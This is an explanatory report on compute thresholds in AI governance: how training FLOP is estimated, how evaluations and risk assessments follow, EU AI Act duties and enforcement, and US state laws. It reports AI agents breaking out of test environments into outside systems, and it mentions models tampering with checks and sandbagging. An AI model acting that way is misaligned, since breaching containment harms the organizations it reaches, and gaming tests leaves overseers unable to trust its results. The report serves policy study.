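# Evaluations and risk assessments after an AI model crosses a compute threshold

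## Training compute, evaluations and safeguards: the basic terms

A developer trains an AI model by running it on a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Since 2023 several governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a model or its developer comes under extra legal duties. The EU's threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at $10^{26}$ FLOP.

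Second-stage scrutiny means the evaluations and risk assessments that a developer, a regulator or an outside tester carries out because a model has crossed a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model above its threshold is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models. Developers must test these models, then assess and reduce the risks. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow as one way to show that they comply.

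### Counting the operations

Compute thresholds are set in FLOP, a measure of the total computation used to train a model. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to how fast it goes.

The usual estimate needs only two facts about a model: the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, $D$. For every token the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, at about twice that cost. Two plus four makes six, so

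$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold and about a third of the old American one.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of almost this size. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates its training compute at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP using the short formula and $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP using a detailed count that includes the extra work on long texts. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models $N$ is the number of active parameters.

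One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reached. Meta used 16,384 chips with a peak of about $10^{15}$ operations per second each. If they ran at 40% of peak, in the middle of the usual range of 20 to 60%, the training run would take about 67 days. Across 23 models for which both kinds of estimate exist, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is accurate enough for a legal threshold when the next candidate threshold is ten times higher.

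Deciding which operations to count is harder than counting them. Most go into one long run called pre-training. Developers then refine the model with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and similar methods. The AI Act counts these too, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (not the similarly titled study for the Commission), Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and downstream companies do it over and over. The 1% figure already looks dated, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 in the stages after pre-training.

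### From compute to risk

A compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for risk. The case for doing so rests on a chain of correlations that Heim and Koessler lay out: more training compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

Loss measures the error in a model's predictions. A language model predicts each token in a passage from the tokens before it. If it gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss on that token from 2.3 to 1.6. Loss falls regularly as training compute increases, and researchers call this kind of relationship a scaling law. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models.

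This link is the strongest of the three, but it holds for a fixed training method, and methods improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling compute every 8.4 months would. At that rate, a developer can match a given model two years later with about a seventh of the operations. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about a third to a fortieth, but even at the slow end, models trained with the threshold amount of compute become more capable each year.

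The link between loss and capability is looser. A capability is something a model can do, such as solving an exam problem or finding a flaw in a program. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts a model's average score over many tasks to some degree, but doesn't reliably predict its score on any single task. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. On others, an ability seems to appear suddenly, sometimes only because the test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. This is a problem for regulators because a dangerous capability is usually a specific ability, not an average.

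Developers can also raise a capability after pre-training with little extra compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model can also solve more problems if it is given more computation at the time of use, to reason at length or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which needs $10^{26}$ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may need only $10^{24}$ when it can make repeated attempts. No existing threshold attaches a duty to computation at the time of use.

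How much risk a capability creates depends mostly on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number, skill and willingness of people who would misuse it, how well society can absorb an attack, and whether the capability helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a model that finds software flaws is useful both to a bank's security team and to thieves targeting the bank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that training compute gives no information about how a model is released to the public or how widely people adopt it.

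Three loose correlations chained together make a weak one, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Pistillo et al. and Erben et al. largely agree, but the three works should not count as independent opinions because Lennart Heim is an author of all of them. The European Commission similarly calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in its guidance, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

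The advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training. A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a run has planned it, and the plan includes $N$ and $D$. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know whether a model will cross a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. All better indicators of risk are available only once there is a model to test.

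### Evaluations and risk assessments

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The simplest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers that a computer can mark. MMLU, a common benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model and judge its quality. For example, a virologist might describe a failed laboratory procedure and see whether the model's advice would fix it. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it act over many steps. The model might have to break into a practice computer network that the testers have built with known weaknesses.

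Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people perform a task. Testers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one the model and the other only a web search, and compare how well each group plans a task such as difficult laboratory work. The difference between the groups is the uplift. It can be small even when the model scores very well on benchmarks, because the volunteers may ask it the wrong questions or find the same help online.

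All of these concern ability, whereas a propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Testers might give it a programming task that it can complete honestly or by tampering with the checks on its work, and count how often it tampers. A capability evaluation would show only that it knows how to tamper. Advocates and regulators often call both kinds "model evaluations", as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) does, but they call for different remedies, such as controls on users when a model can help with a cyberattack and controls on the model itself when it cheats unprompted.

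Any test of ability depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra computation or further training to get a model to show its full ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so testing the model without them may badly understate what users will be able to do with it. They want evaluators to apply such improvements before testing. Evaluators may be the developer's own staff or external evaluators, who are qualified people or organizations independent of the developer.

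Unlike these tests, a risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe the harm from a model is. It draws on evaluations together with facts about users, safeguards and the world. As an invented example, suppose an uplift trial shows that a model raises a criminal group's chance of succeeding at some attack from 1% to 3%. If fifty groups a year make the attempt and all of them can use the model, we should expect one extra successful attack a year. If access controls keep nine in ten of the groups from using it, we should expect one every ten years. The evaluation result is the same in both cases. The number of groups, the effect of the controls and the damage from each attack have to be estimated separately, and for AI those estimates are mostly guesses.

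### Thresholds and mitigations

Compute is one of three quantities that regulators and companies can use to set thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three.

| Threshold | What it measures | How hard it is to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | An input to training | Easy, and possible in advance |
| Capability | What the finished model can do | Hard: it takes a trained model and good elicitation |
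| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | Very hard: estimates for AI are still unreliable |

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which specified safeguards become necessary. It might be the point where a model can guide someone with no biology training through making a known pathogen. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy with such thresholds.

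A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which a model is unacceptable without further measures. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat it as unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in ten thousand. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Choosing those figures is partly a political decision. Checking whether a model complies is a technical problem, and AI lacks a long accident record like aviation's to check against.

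The closer a measure in the table comes to harm, the harder it is to take reliably. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the same trade-off for statistics on how people use a model after release, which may track risk well but are difficult to collect. Koessler and colleagues respond by using compute to select which models to examine, capability to trigger safeguards, and risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

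A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers risk. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They can restrict access, for example by reserving some functions for customers whose identity they have checked. They can also monitor use and cut off people who abuse the model. Finally, they can secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, delay a release, or stop training.

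These measures protect against different things, and some depend on others. Filters and identity checks work only while the developer controls the copy that people use, so they don't restrict someone who steals the weights. Delaying security until test results arrive is also riskier than delaying the other measures, because someone could steal a model before training has finished. Heim and Koessler accept that compute alone can trigger a few such precautions, provided that developers may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

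Training compute gives little guidance on which safeguards a model needs. Two models trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP exceed the EU's threshold by the same amount, but if one is unusually good at biology and the other at breaking into computers, they need different safeguards. The developer knows before training that a model will be large, but must still work out in the second stage which safeguards it needs.

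## What the law requires once a model crosses the threshold

The EU's AI Act requires much more of a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold than the revoked US executive order did or California's law does. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at $6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, six times the EU's threshold. Because the developer wants to sell access to the model in the EU, the Act applies no matter where the company is based.

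### Classification and notification

Article 51, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for this, listed in an annex to the Act, include training compute, benchmark results and the number of business users.

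*Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when the developer learns that it will, whichever is earlier. If our model's training run lasts 90 days at a steady pace, the model passes $10^{25}$ FLOP on day 15, but the developer could have worked out the total from its plan before the run. If the developer knows one to three weeks before the run starts, as Erben and colleagues estimate, the deadline falls between a week before the start and a week after it.

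If a developer does not report a model and the Commission finds out about it, the Commission may designate the model anyway. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Rebutting the presumption

Under Article 52, a developer can try to keep its model out of the class by submitting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer. If its arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the class and the developer must meet all the obligations that come with it.

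The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrow what counts as evidence. The developer must base its case on the model's capabilities, according to a law-firm summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The developer would most naturally compare the model's evaluation results with those of the most advanced models. It might have a good case if it had used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on an inefficient training method and its model ended up well behind the leaders, but probably not if it had put strict filters on a leading model, since filters and identity checks don't change what the underlying model can do.

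The timing makes a rebuttal difficult. The developer submits its arguments with the notification, which for our model is due around the start of training, when there is nothing to evaluate. The developer could offer forecasts based on smaller models, but these are unreliable for specific dangerous abilities. Article 52 provides for a reassessment after six months for models that the Commission has designated, but does not mention one for models that entered the class because of their training compute.

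Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has attempted a rebuttal. The Commission's November 2026 notice on its scientific panel, which covers its first enforcement actions, mentions none. This is weak evidence that none has been attempted, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only the list of models in the class, not the arguments it receives. If the Commission accepted a rebuttal, the only required public sign would be the model's absence from the list.

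### The developer's duties

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarizes the extra duties that Article 55 sets for models in the class. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

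Article 55 requires a developer to assess and reduce the risks its model poses to the EU, but the Act does not specify a capability score at which the developer must restrict access or delay release. If a developer finds that its model can carry out most of the steps of an attack on a company network, for example, someone has to decide what the developer must do to satisfy the duty in that case.

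These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone many of its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, according to a briefing on Mondaq.

### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a code must pass the Commission's assessment before developers can rely on it, and they may use "alternative adequate means" instead. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet every duty in Article 55 and find its own way to show that it has. Under Article 55, only compliance with a formal European technical standard creates a legal presumption that a developer has met the duties the standard covers,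 so signing the Code doesn't give a developer immunity. The Code still matters a great deal in practice because, according to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes what signatories have agreed to do. Our developer would have four weeks after its notification to settle a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must also be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. During development, the developer runs lighter evaluations at points that it has chosen and justified in advance. It may tie these to dates, to the training compute used so far, or to the amount of computation available to the model at the time of use.

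A full risk assessment must come before release. Its central part is the risk analysis, which has five elements. Suppose the developer is worried that criminals will use the model to attack hospital computer networks:

1. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, research papers and the views of hospital security staff.
2. It evaluates the model. The Code covers propensities as well as capabilities, and asks for some open-ended testing to find abilities that nobody expected.
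3. It models the risk by working through a scenario step by step, from a criminal group getting access to the model to a hospital losing its patient records.
4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. It monitors the model after release through user reports, rewards for people who find flaws, and records of misuse. It also gives independent external evaluators free access.

Only the second element involves testing the model. The fourth is the least strict, because the developer may express its risk estimate as a probability, a score or a verbal rating. Two developers could follow the procedure and get the same evaluation results, yet one could rate the risk "moderate" and the other "high".

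The developer then compares its findings with risk tiers it has defined itself, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Before release, it sends a report on the model's risks, evaluations and mitigations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. It must repeat the full assessment if the model's use changes substantially or if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. It must also report serious incidents, within as little as two days if critical infrastructure is affected.

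### What the regulator can do

The AI Office can check the developer's testing and judgements, and its simplest tool is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the developer's documents or anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make such a request.

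Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself in two situations, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may test whether a developer is complying with the Act if the developer's answers to its requests for information are insufficient. Whether or not it has received insufficient answers, it may also investigate systemic risks from a model in the class, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a formal warning called a "qualified alert".

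*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the regulator demand the model's weights, its source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Having the weights helps with elicitation because the evaluator can train the model further and test what it does when it no longer refuses. An evaluator who can only send questions through the public service may see the filters at work and learn little about the model behind them. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer can't see which questions the evaluators asked.

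The Commission can appoint outside experts to run these tests. When judging whether they are independent, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

Under Article 93, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission may request mitigations where its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level. If a developer's own tests produced an alarming result, the AI Office would therefore still have to evaluate the model itself, or have its experts do so, before the Commission could use this power.

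Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Oddly, the clause on these heavier measures does not mention an evaluation, so they need only meet the general condition of being "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely argue in court that a recall without testing fails that condition. Before making any request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers during that dialogue to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

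Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses these requests. The maximum, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks the duties in Article 55, withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

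Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can order interim measures in an emergency before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and it has provisionally found that the developer infringed the Act. A high score on a dangerous task isn't an infringement in itself, so the Commission would have to identify a duty that the developer had apparently broken, such as the duty to mitigate.

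### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission still describes as its "first tool of choice".

The first formal requests for information followed within a month. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the regulator. One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer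 questions about their duties under Article 55.

By then the AI Office had specific break-ins by AI models to look into. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 AI agents were involved. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the real internet.

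Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. The Commission had appointed the panel's members only in June, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a Commission notice of 25 November, summarizes the questions, which covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

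Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent the two companies further questions on Friday 6 November. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If she is right, a regulator that relies on developers' reports will miss some incidents even if the reports are honest.

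It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official says happened with Hugging Face.

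The text of the Act supports both readings, and no court has yet had to choose between them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin before training starts. Under the lawyers' reading, those provisions would have little effect before a model's release. The official's reading gives them more effect, but makes the law's application depend on where an escaped agent goes.

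Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By that account, the AI Office had not evaluated either company's models under Article 92 or requested any measure under Article 93. Formal proceedings could still lead to fines, because the Commission can open them without first evaluating a model.

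Staffing may limit how often the AI Office can run its own tests, because evaluating a leading model with full access to its weights takes specialists who are scarce. In 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The gap is large, though the two figures may not count exactly the same jobs.

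### American laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. A 2023 executive order came closest, and since its repeal states have taken up the subject, with SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The table compares the executive order and the California and New York laws with the AI Act.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Can a result compel a safeguard? |
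|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | Evaluate, assess and mitigate risks, secure the model, report incidents | Yes, through the general duty to mitigate or a Commission request, but no fixed result does so |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | No |
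| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report incidents | Only if the developer's own framework provides for it |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Much as in California |

Our invented model, at $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, would fall under the EU's rules but none of the American ones in the table. It would need about 1.7 times as much training compute to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP.

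President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing models above the threshold. It set a lower threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests and the measures protecting the model's weights. The order attached no consequence to a bad result, so a company could have reported that its model helped novices make a pathogen and then released it without breaking the order. The department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

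California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it applies mitigations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When releasing a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require an outside audit.

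SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework. So if the framework commits the developer to delaying release whenever a model passes a certain biology test, that commitment is legally binding. However, the developer can weaken the commitment, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers also define their own risk tiers under the EU's Code, but the Code is backed by a general duty to mitigate, which developers can't change.

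California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal use. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. The July incidents happened during internal testing, and European lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies to it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a sufficiently bad assessment could have stopped a release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 instead requires disclosure, as California's law does. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

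## The view that evaluations should decide the safeguards

None of these laws sets a test result at which every developer must add a particular safeguard. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for a system that would come much closer to doing so. Regulators would use training compute to choose which models to examine, then use the findings to decide which mitigations each model needs. Pistillo and colleagues divide the work the same way in an article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They describe a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

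### Rough measures and light duties

A regulator who relies on a rough measure will misjudge many individual models, so the consequences of each mistake matter. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder proxies for risk should trigger "less costly and less definitive" requirements, while better proxies may trigger heavier ones.

Suppose a developer trains a harmless model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At the chip-rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the final training run costs about $35 million. If models above the threshold only had to be reported to a regulator and tested, the developer would do some unnecessary paperwork and a round of testing, but if they were barred from release, it would lose its whole investment.

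Heim and Koessler think the light duties are worth having even when a model proves harmless, because governments learn what companies are building and companies have to spend money on understanding their own models. Apart from a few temporary precautions, they would tie heavier duties to compute alone only where the threshold is so high that just a handful of rich companies cross it. Their example is a rule that the largest computing providers must check who their customers are.

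Stricter duties should therefore come with higher thresholds. A 2024 proposal for an American law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have worked roughly this way. As Pistillo and colleagues describe it, developers of smaller models would have had to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would have needed a safety plan and a permit before training. But a permit is a heavy requirement to base on compute alone, so the proposal fits the second half of Heim and Koessler's view better than the first.

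### Why capability tests don't come first

If capability is closer to risk than compute is, regulators could skip the compute threshold and test models directly for dangerous capabilities. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million. He asked at the time whether the state should instead evaluate a system's actual risks, whatever its size.

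Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied within weeks, defending a "two-stage regulatory system". Without a compute threshold to filter models first, developers would have to run slow and expensive evaluations on every new model, including thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous. OpenAI or Google could afford that, but many startups could not. Pistillo and colleagues count more than 200 models trained with over $10^{23}$ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold, and far more were trained with less.

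Another problem is that evaluations require a model that is at least partly trained, so a developer could spend tens of millions of dollars before learning whether the law applied to it. Regulators would also have no basis for requiring good security during the training run. Researchers have tried to forecast capabilities in advance, but Heim and Koessler consider the forecasts too unreliable to use because forecasters disagree widely.

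Capability tests are also easier to game than compute thresholds. A developer can't cut training compute much without making its model worse at the things customers pay for. But it could train the model to fail a known test of dangerous biology while keeping most of its usefulness, or choose whichever of several competing tests gives the most convenient result. Some models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Pistillo and colleagues expect some companies to game compute thresholds too, by finding "creative ways" of accounting for compute, such as outsourcing part of the work.

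Outsiders can check a compute figure more easily than a test result. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, and an inspector can use those records without seeing the model's design or training data. To check a capability result, the inspector may need to repeat the evaluation with extensive access to the model. Even two competent teams may disagree, because the field has no standard method and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. If capability were the first filter, that disagreement could determine whether the law applied to the model.

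Most of these objections also apply to the second stage, where developers can still game tests and results can still be hard to verify. The filter helps mainly by reducing the number of models to examine. Evaluators with thirty models can spend weeks on each, bring in specialists and try fine-tuning. With a thousand, they would have to rely on standard benchmarks, which are the easiest tests to cheat on.

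In a table they call a first pass, Heim and Koessler rate compute's correlation with risk as "medium" and that of capability evaluations as "medium to high". This is a small improvement on which to base a decision about whether to delay a release. The better argument for evaluations is that they show which danger a model poses, and so which safeguards it needs.

Heim and Koessler also considered other first filters. The number of users is a good guide to some risks, but nobody knows it before release. Effective compute adjusts for progress in algorithms by estimating how much training compute an older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. The estimate depends on which test is used to compare the models, and publishing it could reveal a company's technical secrets. Heim and Koessler suggest that companies use effective compute internally and that regulators not use it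 for now.

### Screening in other fields

Regulators of polluted land have used a similar sequence for decades. Superfund is the US Environmental Protection Agency's programme for cleaning up contaminated sites, where surveyors may detect dozens of chemicals. The EPA's *Ecotox Thresholds* (1996) lists, for many chemicals, the concentration above which a site needs further investigation. For dissolved copper in fresh water of standard hardness, it is 11 micrograms per litre.

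The site manager compares that figure with the highest reading at the site. If the highest reading in a stream is 9, the manager can generally stop worrying about copper. If it is 15, the next step is to find out more, such as whether the copper has spread along the whole stream or sits in one hot spot. A reading of 15 doesn't oblige anyone to clean the stream. The EPA's *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)*, which covers a newer set of figures for human health, makes the same distinction. Exceeding a level suggests that a closer look is appropriate, and officials can set cleanup targets for the site once they have completed a full risk assessment.

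The EPA tries to keep misses rare by using the highest reading instead of the average. Where a site has several contaminants, it prefers a stricter table, calculated at a tenth of the usual hazard level, because small doses of different chemicals can add up. It expects to revise the newer figures about twice a year. It also acknowledges that the thresholds in the 1996 list may be too high for chemicals such as DDT that build up along the food chain.

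This is a good precedent for screening first and deciding later, but it lends less support to any particular compute threshold. The EPA's preferred method for setting a water threshold calls for short-term toxicity tests on animals from at least eight families, plus three long-term tests. No comparable data link $10^{25}$ FLOP to a level of harm. Copper also poisons fish directly, whereas compute is only an ingredient of a model that may or may not be dangerous.

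Heim and Koessler's other main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and singles out those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), these platforms must assess the systemic risks that arise from their design and use, then adopt mitigations tailored to those risks. A marketplace full of unsafe toys and a video service that recommends self-harm clips to teenagers might have the same number of users but would need different remedies.

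The first stage is simple to run. Platforms must publish their user numbers and update them at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA* page on very large platforms. The Commission uses these figures to decide which platforms to designate. Under Article 33, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the Commission must change the user threshold whenever the EU's population has grown or shrunk by at least 5%. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold as technology changes, but gives no such formula.

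User numbers measure risk more directly than compute does, because users are the people a harmful platform could reach. However, users can be counted only once a service is running. That may be early enough for a social network that grows over several years, but it is too late for a model that someone could steal during training. The Digital Services Act also does not set a level of risk at which a platform must adopt a given mitigation. It is a precedent for filtering first and then assessing, but it leaves open how binding the assessment should be.

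Vague filters also cause problems because countries can interpret them differently. EU data-protection law requires an impact assessment from organizations that process personal data "on a large scale", and member states have set different numerical thresholds for that phrase. A single compute threshold would at least be the same in every member state.

### What a filter gains and loses

As a hypothetical example, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 5 are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 30 models, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. Evaluators then test those 30 with an evaluation that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

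On average they catch $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ dangerous models and raise $0.1 \times 26 = 2.6$ false alarms. So 55% of their alarms (3.2 of 5.8) are correct. The table compares this with testing every model and with setting a lower threshold that flags 100 models, including all 5 dangerous ones.

| Approach | Models tested | Dangerous models caught (of 5) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
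|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 4.0 | 99.5 | 4% |
| Threshold that flags 30 | 30 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 55% |
| Lower threshold that flags 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 30% |

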